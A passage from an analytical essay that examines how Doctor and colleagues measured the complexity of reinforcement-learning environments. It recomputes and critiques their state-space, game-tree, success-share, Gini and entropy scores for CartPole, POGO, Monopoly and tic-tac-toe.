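The game-tree score is just as sensitive to the number of ticks. With 200 ticks instead of 100, the two-dimensional score rises from 30.4 to 60.5, level with the three-dimensional version. Using 200 would have been reasonable, since Doctor and colleagues themselves define success as 200 time steps when they estimate how often action sequences succeed, and *Easy as ABCs* gives 200 steps as the limit in the original release of the standard game. The number of ticks can also double without making the game longer, because 100 ticks of 0.02 seconds and 200 ticks of 0.01 seconds both take two seconds.

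In three dimensions, the state-space score depends mostly on the number of balls. Each ball adds three positions and three velocities, which multiplies the number of states by 10<sup>9</sup>. Doctor and colleagues allow zero to four balls, so the score can range from 15 to 51, with 24 for one ball. The game-tree score stays at 60.3 regardless of the number of balls, because the agent still has four pushes.

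The four pushes may also not be the only actions. In a separate calculation, Doctor and colleagues report an entropy of 2.322 bits for randomly chosen actions in the three-dimensional game. Five equally likely actions would give that value, while four would give 2 bits. The fifth action may be to do nothing. With five actions, the game-tree score would be 70.

### The "game-space" score

Doctor and colleagues calculate a third score, for the range of CartPole games an agent might meet. In two dimensions, eight properties can each take 10 values: the size and mass of the cart, the length and mass of the pole, the push force, gravity, friction and the length of the track. That makes 10<sup>8</sup> versions of the game. Each can start in any of 10<sup>6</sup> states, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> games and a score of 14.

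For three dimensions, Doctor and colleagues report a score of 27, but the same rule gives 34.7. Ten properties with 10 values each, and five possible numbers of balls, make 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> versions. Multiplying by the 10<sup>24</sup> states gives 5 × 10<sup>34</sup>, a score of 34.7. Doctor and colleagues instead multiply 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> versions by 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> starting states. The first number appears to count four possible numbers of balls, although their list has five, and they do not explain the second. Even 34.7 is correct only if every game starts with one ball. Including games with four balls, which have 10<sup>51</sup> possible starting states, raises the score to about 61.

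The formula for the game-space score of the Polycraft task POGO differs from the one used for CartPole. It multiplies the number of states by the maximum game length and the number of actions. By that formula, two-dimensional CartPole would score 8.3 instead of 14, so the two tasks' game-space scores are not comparable, even if all the arithmetic is right.

### Reporting the growth rate instead

One way to avoid choosing a bin size is to report how fast the count grows as the bins shrink. If bins of width *e* give a count proportional to *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, the exponent *d* does not depend on the width. In two-dimensional CartPole, bins ten times narrower give 10<sup>4</sup> times as many states, so *d* is 4, the number of variables. The three-dimensional version with one ball has 16 variables, so *d* is 16. The difference between their state-space scores grows from 18 points with the original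 bins to 30 with bins ten times narrower and 42 with bins a hundred times narrower, while the exponents stay at 4 and 16.

The exponent has some bearing on how hard a task is to learn. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the complexity of dividing the space into equal cells grows exponentially with the dimension. It describes a method that starts with large cells and splits only those that the agent visits often and that seem likely to yield high rewards. The bound on the reward this method loses while learning still depends on the dimension of the combined space of states and actions.

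But the exponent does not reflect the size of the environment, as a calculation in *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) shows. If moving one unit along a line from *a* to *b* can change the outcome by at most *L*, then keeping the change within each bin below *r*/8 requires bins no longer than *r*/(8*L*), or about 8*L*(*b* − *a*)/*r* bins. As *r* shrinks, this number grows like 1/*r*, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *L*, so the exponent is 1 whether a track is five metres long or five thousand kilometres.

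The exponent *d* is useless for board games. The number of positions in tic-tac-toe, chess and Go does not change with resolution, so *d* is 0 for all three. A ranking by growth rate would put CartPole above Go and tie Go with tic-tac-toe.

The exponent also counts variables that have nothing to do with the task. A ball rolling in a sealed room next door would add 6 to *d*. The zooming dimension, a refinement from learning theory, partly corrects for this by counting only the cells where the agent's action is nearly as good as the best one. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) uses it to limit an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. According to *Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2025), the relevant dimension can be much smaller than the number of state and action variables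 together. But calculating the zooming dimension requires knowing how good every action is in every state, which is roughly what the agent is trying to learn. It also changes with the rewards, so it describes a task rather than an environment.

### Open game worlds

A rich game world can be counted as having fewer states than the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. *PokeGym* (2026), a benchmark set in an open three-dimensional game world, defines a state by the player's position on the map and the direction of the camera. With steps of one unit and one degree, the smallest map, with an area of 186.65, has about 67,000 states, and the largest, with an area of 2,418.12, has about 870,000. Their scores are 4.8 and 5.9, both below the 6 for two-dimensional CartPole.

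The count leaves out the other characters, the player's height and the tilt of the camera, but the benchmark's designers still describe a "massive state space". Most people would agree that finding one's way around such a world from images alone is harder than balancing a pole. State counts cannot confirm this, because the largest map has fewer states than CartPole with a million states but more than CartPole with ten thousand.

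Decisions about what to leave out can change a count even more than bin sizes do. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, gives 10<sup>139</sup> possible teams, compared with 10<sup>17</sup> possible line-ups in Dota, a video game for two teams of five heroes. But the Pokémon figure includes about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways of setting up each of a team's six members, while the Dota figure covers only the choice of heroes, for both teams. If we count only the choice of characters for one team, Pokémon has about 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities and Dota about 2.4 × 10<sup>8</sup>, which shrinks the gap from 122 powers of ten to 6.

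### POGO, and the 43 actions

In POGO, the agent must craft a pogo stick. It starts in a field of 30 by 30 positions, with up to two side rooms of 14 by 14, so it can stand in at most 900 + 2 × 196 = 1,292 places. Doctor and colleagues estimate that the task has 1.2 × 10<sup>60</sup> states, a score of 60.1. They multiplied the possible positions and configurations of everything in the task but do not list the factors.

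A rough check suggests that positions account for most of the state count. The task has four characters (the agent, its rival and two traders), five trees, four diamond blocks, four platinum blocks, a crafting table, a chest and a safe. There are about 10<sup>57</sup> ways to arrange these in 1,292 places if blocks of the same kind are interchangeable.

Most of those arrangements are different starting layouts. The agent can mine a diamond block but has no action for putting it back down, so it cannot get from one layout to another. If we count only the states the agent can reach from one layout, as in chess, the positions of the four characters and the presence or absence of each tree and ore block give about 10<sup>16</sup> states. This count leaves out inventories and newly planted trees.

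Counting inventories could greatly increase the number of states. The agent has 36 slots, and Polycraft World has about 5,000 kinds of item. If each slot could be empty or hold any item, there would be 5,001<sup>36</sup>, or about 10<sup>133</sup>, possible inventories. Combined with the 10<sup>57</sup> arrangements, that would give POGO about 10<sup>190</sup> states, more than Go's 10<sup>170</sup>. Hardly any of those inventories could occur in the task, but whoever counts the states has to decide which ones to include.

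The number of actions also depends on exclusions. Doctor and colleagues arrive at 43 by leaving out:

- teleporting, which could take the agent to any of up to 1,292 places
- all eight commands for sensing the world, because they do not advance the game by a tick
- placing, selecting, using or deleting any item except the four they consider potentially useful (pickaxe, tree tap, sapling and key)

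The 43 actions include eight directions of movement, turning, tilting the view, doing nothing and giving up. Over 500 steps, the game tree has 43<sup>500</sup> end points, which gives a score of 816.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Giving up ends the game, so no sequence that contains it can last 500 steps. Leaving it out divides the number of end points by more than 100,000 but lowers the score by only 5 points.

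Teleporting makes a much bigger difference. Adding 1,292 destinations would give the agent 1,335 actions and raise the score to 1,563, unless games also became about half as long. Yet teleporting makes the task easier, since one command can replace a long walk to a tree. Extra options enlarge the game tree even if they are shortcuts.

The 500 steps are the typical length of a successful game by the AI agents that researchers had evaluated. If better agents needed only 250 steps, the score would fall to 408. Doctor and colleagues classify game-tree complexity as extrinsic, so they intend the score to depend partly on the agent. But for CartPole they used the longest possible game instead of the average one. Doing the same for POGO, which has a limit of 2,000 actions, would give a score of 3,267.

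### A corridor as complex as POGO

POGO's game-tree score of 816.7 is far above Go's 360 because its games are longer. The score is the length of the game multiplied by the logarithm of the number of options per turn, and although Go has more options, its games last only about 150 plies. But many of POGO's action sequences lead to the same state, since the agent can step left and then right and be back where it started, whereas each stone in Go changes the rest of the game. On average, POGO has about 10<sup>757</sup> action sequences for every state.

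A hypothetical corridor is 500 steps long, and an agent in it has 43 actions to choose from at each step. Every action moves the agent one step forward, and it wins when it reaches the end, so an agent that picks actions at random plays perfectly. There are 43<sup>500</sup> possible action sequences, which gives the corridor a game-tree score of 816.7, the same as POGO's and more than twice that of Go.

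The state-space score does identify the corridor as simple, since it has only 501 states and scores 2.7. But adding 190 wall lamps that each switch on and off at random raises the number of states to about 10<sup>60</sup>. The corridor then matches POGO on both measures, even though the agent still cannot lose. In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025), who helped develop the framework, define complexity by the capacity an agent needs to succeed, which would put the corridor near the bottom of the scale with or without the lamps.

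Counting actions with the same effect as one action fixes the score when the actions are exact duplicates. The corridor then has one action per step and a game-tree score of 0. In real control tasks, however, actions are more often nearly the same. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) reports experiments on a version of CartPole in which the agent also chooses how hard to push, from 501 levels of force. Small subsets of these levels earned almost the same reward as the full set. Over 100 ticks, 501 levels give a game-tree score of 270, compared with 30 for the usual two pushes and 123 for chess. Merging similar pushes would lower the score, but someone would first have to decide how similar two pushes must be, which means choosing bins again.

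Near-duplicates can still hurt an agent's performance. In experiments on simulated robots, *RN-D* (2026) varied the number of bins for each action from 21 to 1,001, and performance generally fell as the number rose. In a cube-stacking task, the method's own networks performed well with small and moderate numbers of bins but much worse with more than 100. The robot and the cubes stayed the same, so the extra difficulty came from how the researchers had divided the agent's choices.

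## The share of action sequences that succeed

The hypothetical corridor with wall lamps matches POGO on both state count and game-tree score, but an agent that picks actions at random always succeeds in the corridor and practically never in POGO. Doctor and colleagues have a second measure for this difference, which they call sparsity: the proportion of possible attempts that lead to success. Since a sparse task is one where this proportion is low, "success share" is a clearer name for it:

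success share = (action sequences that achieve the task) / (all action sequences of the same length)

### What the count requires

Before counting, someone has to fix the length of the sequences, define success, and limit the agent to a finite set of actions. The formula also gives every sequence equal weight. Both the length and the weighting matter. In tic-tac-toe, the first player wins 51.4% of all possible games, but 58.5% of the time when both players move at random. The second figure is higher because any particular short game is more likely under random play than any particular long one. A given game of five plies is 24 times as likely as a given game of nine, and the first player wins every five-ply game.

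The two figures agree if every game continues until the board is full and the first completed line decides the winner. A game won after five plies then counts 24 times, once for each order of filling the last four squares, and the share of wins becomes 58.5%. In general, if all sequences have the same length and every action is always available, the share of sequences that succeed equals the probability that an agent acting at random succeeds.

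In a game with an opponent, the action sequences include the opponent's moves. If the opponent is a program with its own strategy, only the agent's moves vary, and the share that succeed depends on the program. Against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, no sequence wins, so the share is zero. With dice, the same list of actions can succeed in one game and fail in the next, so the count has to be averaged over the possible rolls.

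The share also depends on which actions the agent has. Giving it two identical buttons for every action leaves the share unchanged, because the numbers of successful and unsuccessful sequences grow by the same factor. Adding useless buttons lowers the share. If the agent can choose any force from a continuous range, there are infinitely many sequences, and the share depends on how the researcher distributes probability over that range.

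### CartPole as a random walk

For CartPole, Doctor and colleagues simplified the physics to make the count possible. They measured how many pushes in the same direction the pole withstands, which averaged 9.37 in the two-dimensional game. They then treated each push as a step towards failure on one side or the other, and used random sampling to estimate how many sequences last 200 steps.

This is a random walk between two barriers. The walker's position is the number of pushes to the right minus the number to the left. It starts at 0, moves by 1 at each step, and stops if it reaches 10 or −10, since the pole survives nine pushes in one direction but usually not ten. *A Note on Random Walks with Absorbing barriers and Sequential Monte Carlo* (Del Moral and Jasra, 2016) traces such walks to a gambling problem that Pascal put to Fermat in 1656. Counting the surviving sequences is a standard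 problem in combinatorics, and *Lattice Path Enumeration* (2015) gives an exact formula for the number of paths that stay between two lines.

For long walks, there is a simple approximation. The walkers that are still going settle into a fixed pattern, with most near the middle and few near the barriers. The pattern has the shape of a cosine arch that falls to zero at 10 and −10. At each step, half the walkers at every position move left and half move right, so the new number at a position is the average of the old numbers on either side. Averaging a cosine arch in this way keeps its shape and multiplies its height by cos(π/20), or 0.9877, so about 1.2% of the remaining walkers hit a barrier at each step. A factor of 4/π corrects for the fact that all the walkers start in the middle. The share that survives 200 steps is therefore about

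(4/π) × cos<sup>200</sup>(π/20) ≈ 0.11

Doctor and colleagues report 0.117, which is close. The result is sensitive to both the number of steps and the position of the barriers:

| Imbalance at which the pole falls | Share surviving 100 steps | Share surviving 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pushes | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 pushes | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 11 pushes | 0.46 | 0.17 |

With the 100 ticks that they used for CartPole's game-tree score, the share would have been about 0.37.

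They also tried a version with gravity raised from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared. The pole then stayed up for 9.22 pushes in one direction, and the share fell only to 0.112. In the random walk, both versions have barriers at 10 and −10, so their shares should be equal. The reported gap could be sampling error, since with 10,000 random sequences for each version, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

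Yet the extra gravity made the task much harder for trained agents. It roughly halved the average performance of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The success share did not reflect this because the random walk leaves out the pole's instability. In the walk, a push to the left exactly cancels a push to the right, but a leaning pole falls faster and faster. With the usual cart and pole, a small uncorrected tilt grows by about 8% per 0.02-second tick under normal gravity and by about 40% under the raised gravity. Gravity makes little difference over nine pushes in one direction from upright, because the pushes themselves cause much of the pole's fall, but it makes a large difference over 200 ticks.

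Even under normal gravity, a tilt that grows 8% per tick becomes millions of times larger over 200 ticks. A fixed list of actions such as "left, right, left, right" can't correct for this, so it works only from an almost perfect starting position. The true share of sequences that keep the simulated pole up for 200 ticks must be far below 0.117. An agent that observes the pole can correct each tilt while it is small, so the share of successful policies is a different quantity.

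The value for three-dimensional CartPole, 0.054, is harder to reproduce. The pole survives 10.6 pushes in one direction, so it falls at an imbalance of about 11, and the agent can push in four directions. Doctor and colleagues write that they applied the same idea along two axes, and they acknowledge that the axes are not independent. The result depends on how the two combine:

- If the pole falls only when the pushes along a single axis are out of balance by 11, about 0.21 of the sequences survive. This is more than in two dimensions, because each axis receives only about half the pushes.
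- If the imbalances along the two axes add up, and the pole falls when their sum reaches 11, the share is about 0.027.

The reported value lies between these. Whether the third dimension makes success rarer therefore depends on an assumption about how the pole falls.

### A tree twelve moves away

POGO has far too many possible games for a similar calculation, so Doctor and colleagues simplified the task to collecting wood from one tree. The agent has to move seven times straight up the map and five times diagonally up and to the left, then use the command that breaks a block. The 12 moves can come in any order, which gives 12! / (7! × 5!) = 792 successful sequences. With 43 possible actions at each of 13 steps, there are 43<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, sequences. The share that succeeds is 792 / 43<sup>13</sup>, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>.

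The count of 792 is too low because the agent can move in eight directions. For example, it can replace two moves straight up with one up-left and one up-right, and end in the same place. Including such routes gives 16,236 shortest routes and a share of about 9.4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, about twenty times as high.

The conclusion that Doctor and colleagues draw from the example has a larger problem. They argue that each extra action allowed multiplies the number of possible sequences by 43 and the number of successful ones by at most 43. The share could then not rise as games get longer, and 10<sup>−19</sup> would be an upper limit for POGO as a whole.

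If the agent instead succeeds as soon as it has the wood, raising the limit can never lower the share. Any successful sequence of 13 actions remains successful whatever the agent does next, so allowing a fourteenth action turns the 792 successful sequences into 43 × 792 = 34,056. It also allows new ones. For example, the agent could do nothing once at any of 13 points before breaking the block, which adds 13 × 792 = 10,296 successful sequences. The share rises by at least 30%, to about 6.0 × 10<sup>−19</sup>.

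The argument can fail even if a sequence counts only when its last action completes the task. Suppose four of the 43 actions, such as trying to craft something without materials, have no effect at that stage. Inserting one of them at any of 13 points gives 13 × 4 = 52 new sequences for each old one, while the total number of possible sequences grows only by a factor of 43.

A longer step limit lowers the share of action sequences that succeed in CartPole, where the agent has to avoid failure throughout, but raises it in a task that the agent has to complete only once. Giving both tasks the same limit, such as 200 steps, would not remove this difference.

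Given enough time, an agent acting at random in Minecraft can make some progress. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) defines a task called Treechop, in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a point for each unit of wood, up to 64. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) reports that random play averaged 3.81 points over its best 100 consecutive episodes. Choosing the best stretch inflates the average, and starting in a forest makes wood easier to find. Still, random play does collect wood, and whether it succeeds at Treechop depends on whether the threshold is one unit or 64.

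The tree example also shows an advantage of the success share over the game-tree score, which is that it accounts for shortcuts. Letting the agent teleport gives it 1,335 actions and nearly doubles POGO's game-tree score, even though the agent could now get the wood in two actions, by teleporting to the right place and breaking the block. The share for sequences of two actions is 1/1,335<sup>2</sup>, or about 5.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, a trillion times higher than before. But adding 43 useless actions would divide the original share by 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192, although an agent that ignored them would find the task just as easy.

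### Shares too small to sample

When nobody can count the successful sequences, their share can be estimated by trying random ones. This works for the CartPole walk. If the true share is 0.11, about 800 random sequences are enough to estimate it with a standard error of a tenth of its value. For the tree task, with a share of 4.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, one would need about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequences to expect a single success. A computer trying a million sequences per second would take about 70,000 years to run them, and a hundred times longer to match the precision of the CartPole estimate.

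A sample without any successes gives only an upper limit. If a million random runs all fail, the share is probably below three in a million, but it could be 10<sup>−7</sup> or 10<sup>−19</sup>. This happens in practice. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft with 17 actions and a limit of 10,000 steps. An achievement counts if the player unlocks it at least once before the game ends. The results for random actions and for human experts include these:

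| Achievement | Random actions | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 73% |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 67% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 100% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 100% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 100% |
| Collect a diamond | 0.0% | 12% |

The random rates fall steeply along the chain from wood to table to pickaxe to stone, because each item requires the ones before it. Human experts completed the whole chain in every game. The random rates for stone and diamonds both round to zero, although the experts found diamonds much harder to get. At the top of the table, random actions did better than the experts, presumably because going to sleep is one of the 17 actions and a random agent tries it often.

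These rates are averages over games of different lengths on different maps, because a game ends early if the player dies and every game has a new map. They are therefore not strictly the share of action sequences that succeed.

Some methods estimate small shares better than plain sampling does. For a random walk between barriers, Del Moral and Jasra point out that the relative variance of plain sampling is inversely proportional to the probability of survival, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps. They compare this with sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many walks at once and replaces any walk that hits a barrier with a copy of one that is still going. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each step, and its relative variance generally grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

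The same approach would work for the tree. Thirteen correct actions in a row are extremely unlikely, but at each step about one sequence in 26, on average, stays on a shortest route. A program could start with 10,000 copies of the agent, let each take one action, discard those that leave the shortest routes, refill the population with copies of the rest, and repeat. After 13 rounds and 130,000 actions, the estimate would have an error of roughly 20%. With plain trials, it would take 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> attempts to expect a single success.

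However, the programmer has to know what progress looks like. When the goal is wood, distance to the tree is an obvious guide. For the full POGO task, the programmer would already have to know much of the solution, including that the wood is for a tree tap, that the tap yields rubber, and that the pogo stick needs the rubber.

### What Monopoly's 25% measures

Doctor and colleagues give a range of 0 to 25% for Monopoly, without counting or sampling action sequences. The two ends of the range measure different things. They expect a realistic game to be much closer to 0.

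The lower end is the probability of getting from one arbitrarily chosen state of the game to another. With up to 10<sup>80</sup> states, that probability is close to zero, as it would be in any environment with a vast number of states. It has little to do with winning, because a player doesn't need to reach one particular arrangement of cash and properties.

The upper end is the 25% chance that any given player wins among four evenly matched players. It depends only on the number of players, so it would be the same for any four-player game with one winner, whether the players are beginners or champions. With two players it would be 50%, and with six about 17%. It is also not an upper limit on an agent's chance of success, since Doctor and colleagues themselves cite win probabilities of 50% to 80% for good strategies.

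Calculating a success share as for CartPole would require specifying the opponents and averaging over the dice and cards. If all four players acted at random, each would again win about 25% of the finished games, by symmetry. A fixed list of actions would do much worse against three competent opponents, because most of its purchases and trades would be impossible or unwise by the time they came up.

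### The Gini index

Doctor and colleagues also measure sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008) recommended it for signals in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. A signal is sparse if a few of the numbers describing it contain most of its energy.

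The index is 1 minus twice the weighted sum of each value's share of the total. With the *N* values sorted from smallest to largest, the share in position *k* has a weight of (*N* − *k* + ½)/*N*, so the smallest values have the largest weights. For the values 0, 1, 3 and 5, the total is 9 and the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is (0 + 0.625 + 1.125 + 0.625)/9 = 0.264, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.264 = 0.472.

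Hurley and Rickard set out six criteria for a good measure of sparsity. Four come from work on inequality by the economist Hugh Dalton. The table applies each of them to the same four values:

| Criterion | What should happen | Example | Gini index (originally 0.472) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Taking from a large value to give to a small one lowers sparsity | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.361 |
| Scaling | Multiplying every value by the same number changes nothing | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0.472 |
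| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every value lowers sparsity | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0.327 |
| Cloning | Adding an exact copy of the whole list changes nothing | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0.472 |
| Bill Gates | Making one value very large raises sparsity | 0, 1, 3, 20 | 0.646 |
| Babies | Adding zeros raises sparsity | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0.648 |

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies the Robin Hood and Scaling criteria also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies as well. Of the 15 measures they compared, only the Gini index satisfied all six criteria. The Hoyer measure came closest, failing only Cloning, which they concede is debatable for some purposes. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists a second measure that satisfies all six, the PQ index.

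The criteria describe how a measure of unevenness should behave, but whether unevenness is relevant depends on what the listed values represent. Doctor and colleagues apply the index to measurements in the Iris flower dataset, the pixels of images, and the scores of trained agents.

### Two scales that run in opposite directions

They trained about 1,400 DQN agents on each version of CartPole. Every network had six layers of 32 nodes and stopped training after 100,000 interactions with the game, whether or not it was still improving. They calculated the Gini index of the scores within each version. They consider this index analogous to the share of action sequences that succeed, because it reflects what a search of fixed length finds.

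A sparse task has a low success share but a high Gini index. For a list with a 1 for every successful sequence and a 0 for every failure, the Gini index is exactly 1 minus the success share, so if one sequence in ten succeeds, the index is 0.9. Hurley and Rickard ran a similar test with random lists of zeros and ones, and the index rose as the ones became rarer.

| CartPole version | Success share | Gini index of successes and failures | Reported Gini index of agents' scores |
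|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.117 | 0.883 | 0.092 |
| Two dimensions, raised gravity | 0.112 | 0.888 | 0.097 |
| Three dimensions | 0.054 | 0.946 | 0.026 |

Doctor and colleagues observe that both of their measures are similar for the two-dimensional versions of the game and much lower for the three-dimensional version, and they interpret both low values as lower sparsity. But the measures conflict, because the low success share means that the three-dimensional version is the sparsest of the three, while the low Gini index means that it is the least sparse.

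The conflict is unsurprising, because the scores of trained agents are weak evidence of how rare success is. The Gini index is half the average difference between two randomly chosen scores, divided by the mean score. An index of 0.092 means that two agents' scores typically differ by about 18% of the mean, and 0.026 means about 5%. So the agents performed more alike in three dimensions, but the index doesn't show whether they performed well or badly. Under the Scaling criterion, dividing every score by ten must leave the index unchanged. The index would be 0 whether every agent dropped the pole after 20 steps or balanced it for 200.

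## Entropy as a measure of diversity

Doctor and colleagues' third measure, diversity, is meant to express how hard it is to summarise what an environment contains. In the workshop version, they described a game as diverse if different states allow different actions, or if the same action has different effects in different states. The 2023 paper quantifies diversity using Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome drawn from a probability distribution.

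### A coin, a die and a list of outcomes

An outcome with probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Each side of a fair coin carries 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the entropy is their weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. A fair die has an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 6 = 2.58 bits. Loading it so that a six comes up half the time and every other face 10% of the time lowers the entropy to 2.16 bits.

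Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by log<sub>2</sub> *N*, the largest value possible with *N* outcomes. The fair coin and the fair die both score 1, the biased coin 0.47 and the loaded die 0.84. Doctor and colleagues normalise so that they can compare environments, but the normalised score no longer reflects the number of outcomes. A lottery with a million equally likely tickets scores 1, the same as the fair coin.

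Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so the entropy of a die roll depends on what is recorded. Recording the face of a fair die gives 2.58 bits, recording only whether the number is even gives 1 bit, and recording only whether it is a six gives 0.65 bits. Normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, also depends on which outcomes are listed as possible. If the list for a fair coin includes landing on its edge and getting lost as well as heads and tails, and those two extra outcomes never happen, the entropy stays at 1 bit but the maximum rises from 1 bit to 2, so the normalised entropy falls from 1 to 0.5.

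Calculating the entropy of a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a pole, also requires choosing bins. Halving the bin width adds about 1 bit if the values are spread smoothly. Doctor and colleagues warn about this and advise using the same bin sizes and the same definition of probabilities for every environment being compared, but they defined the probabilities differently in each of their own test cases.

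| Environment | What the probabilities describe | Reported entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Which ply a position belongs to | 0.396, normalised |
| Monopoly | Which player wins | 0.52 to 1.0, normalised |
| POGO | Which element of the task an item in its description refers to | 0.870, normalised |
| CartPole, two dimensions | The value of each feature under random play | 20.6 bits, summed |
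| The same with raised gravity | The value of each feature under random play | 17.6 bits, summed |
| CartPole, three dimensions | The value of each feature under random play | 100.0 bits, summed |

### Who wins at Monopoly

Four evenly matched Monopoly players each win a quarter of the games. The entropy of the winner is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, which is the maximum, so the normalised value is 1. Doctor and colleagues then consider players with an advantage. They put the chance of winning at 80% for a player who owns all the railroads, and at 50% for one who owns both Boardwalk and Park Place. With 80%, each of the other three players wins 6.7% of the time, and the entropy is

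0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 3.907 = 1.04 bits

Half of that is 0.52. With 50%, the entropy is 1.79 bits and the normalised value 0.90. Both agree with the published figures.

The arithmetic is right, but the score has almost nothing to do with Monopoly itself. Four people drawing straws would also score 1. If one player won 99% of Monopoly games, the score would fall to 0.05, even with the same board, cards and rules.

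Doctor and colleagues also give 1.0 as the value that does not depend on the agent, because Monopoly is a zero-sum game. But in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, which does not make the players equally likely to win. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, and two perfect players always draw, so the entropy of the result is 0. If both players move at random, the first wins 58.5% of games, the second wins 28.8% and the rest are draws, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.85. The Monopoly method therefore gives tic-tac-toe any value from 0 to at least 0.85, depending on who plays.

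### Positions per ply in tic-tac-toe

For tic-tac-toe, Doctor and colleagues used the number of distinct states at each ply. Their counting formula gives 1, 9, 72, 252, 756, 1,260, 1,680, 1,260, 630 and 126 boards with zero to nine marks, respectively. Dividing each number by the total of 6,046 gives ten probabilities, with an entropy of 2.57 bits. The maximum for ten outcomes is 3.32 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.77.

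The published value is 0.3959. Other ways of counting do not explain the difference:

| Boards counted | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Boards with the right balance of X's and O's | 0.77 |
| The same without the empty board | 0.81 |
| Legal positions | 0.76 |
| Legal positions, ignoring rotations and reflections | 0.78 |

To get 0.3959 from 2.57 bits, one would have to divide by the maximum for about 90 outcomes, and tic-tac-toe has only ten stages.

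Even the corrected value measures only how evenly the positions are distributed over the stages of play, although Doctor and colleagues interpret it as the diversity of the moves a player can make. The 500-step corridor in which every action leads one step forward has one state at each stage, so it would score 1, the maximum, by this method.

### An inventory of POGO

For POGO, Doctor and colleagues wrote a description of the task and calculated each element's share of it. A tree or a block of ore takes three units of information: its name and two coordinates. A chest takes 81, because it also has 39 slots, each with a kind of item and a quantity. A character takes 86, because it has everything a chest has and can also wear four pieces of equipment and hold one item. The two traders are characters, so they account for 172 units, about a quarter of the description, while the five trees account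 for only 15. The number of actions is counted as an eleventh element. Treating these shares as probabilities gives the normalised entropy of 0.870.

This value is nearly reproducible. The 43 actions in the list give 0.868, while the published shares fit 48 actions, which give 0.870. Other choices in the description affect the score more. The text lists the crafting table among the objects that need three units, but the calculation uses 81. With three units, the score is 0.82. The calculation also groups the traders into one element and the trees into another. Counting every trader, tree and block separately gives the same description 23 elements instead of 11 and a score of 0.75.

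Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that such a description is subjective, and suggest checking that each element's share matches its contribution to the task's complexity. Their own description looks doubtful by that test, because most of the units are inventory slots, and they note elsewhere that the agents' inventories are empty most of the time.

### CartPole under random play

Doctor and colleagues measured entropy from data only for CartPole. They let an agent choose its actions at random, collected 20,000 samples for each feature-action pair, and divided each feature's range into 256 bins. They then calculated each feature's entropy and added them up. They point out that random play needs no particular agent, so the measure can still count as intrinsic.

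The sums are not normalised, so they grow with the number of features. With 256 bins, a feature can have at most 8 bits, so the four features of the two-dimensional game can have at most 32. Its 20.6 bits are 64% of that. Doctor and colleagues do not list the features they used for the three-dimensional game, but in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) report that an agent observes six numbers for the cart, seven for the pole, six for each ball and 24 for the walls. The walls do not move, so they add no entropy. With one ball, 100 bits divided among the remaining 19 numbers is 5.3 bits each, compared with 5.1 bits per feature in two dimensions. If these were the features, nearly all of the fivefold increase comes from adding up more numbers, which the state count already measures.

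Adding entropies also counts shared information more than once. The total equals the entropy of the whole state only if the features are independent. Recording the cart's position in both metres and feet would add several bits to the total without changing the game. The pole's orientation may also be partly double-counted, since it has three degrees of freedom but the observations describe it with four numbers.

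The number of bins also affects the total. With 128 bins instead of 256, each of the four features in the two-dimensional game would lose about 1 bit, and the total would fall from 20.6 to roughly 16.6. Normalising would only partly correct for this, since the maximum would fall from 32 to 28 and the ratio from 0.64 to about 0.59.

Doctor and colleagues report the entropy of the actions separately. The value in three dimensions, 2.322 bits, comes from five actions, which Boult and colleagues list as front, back, left, right and no action. When an agent picks evenly among its actions, their entropy is always the logarithm of their number, so it gives no information about the game beyond how many actions there are.

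### Stronger gravity, lower entropy

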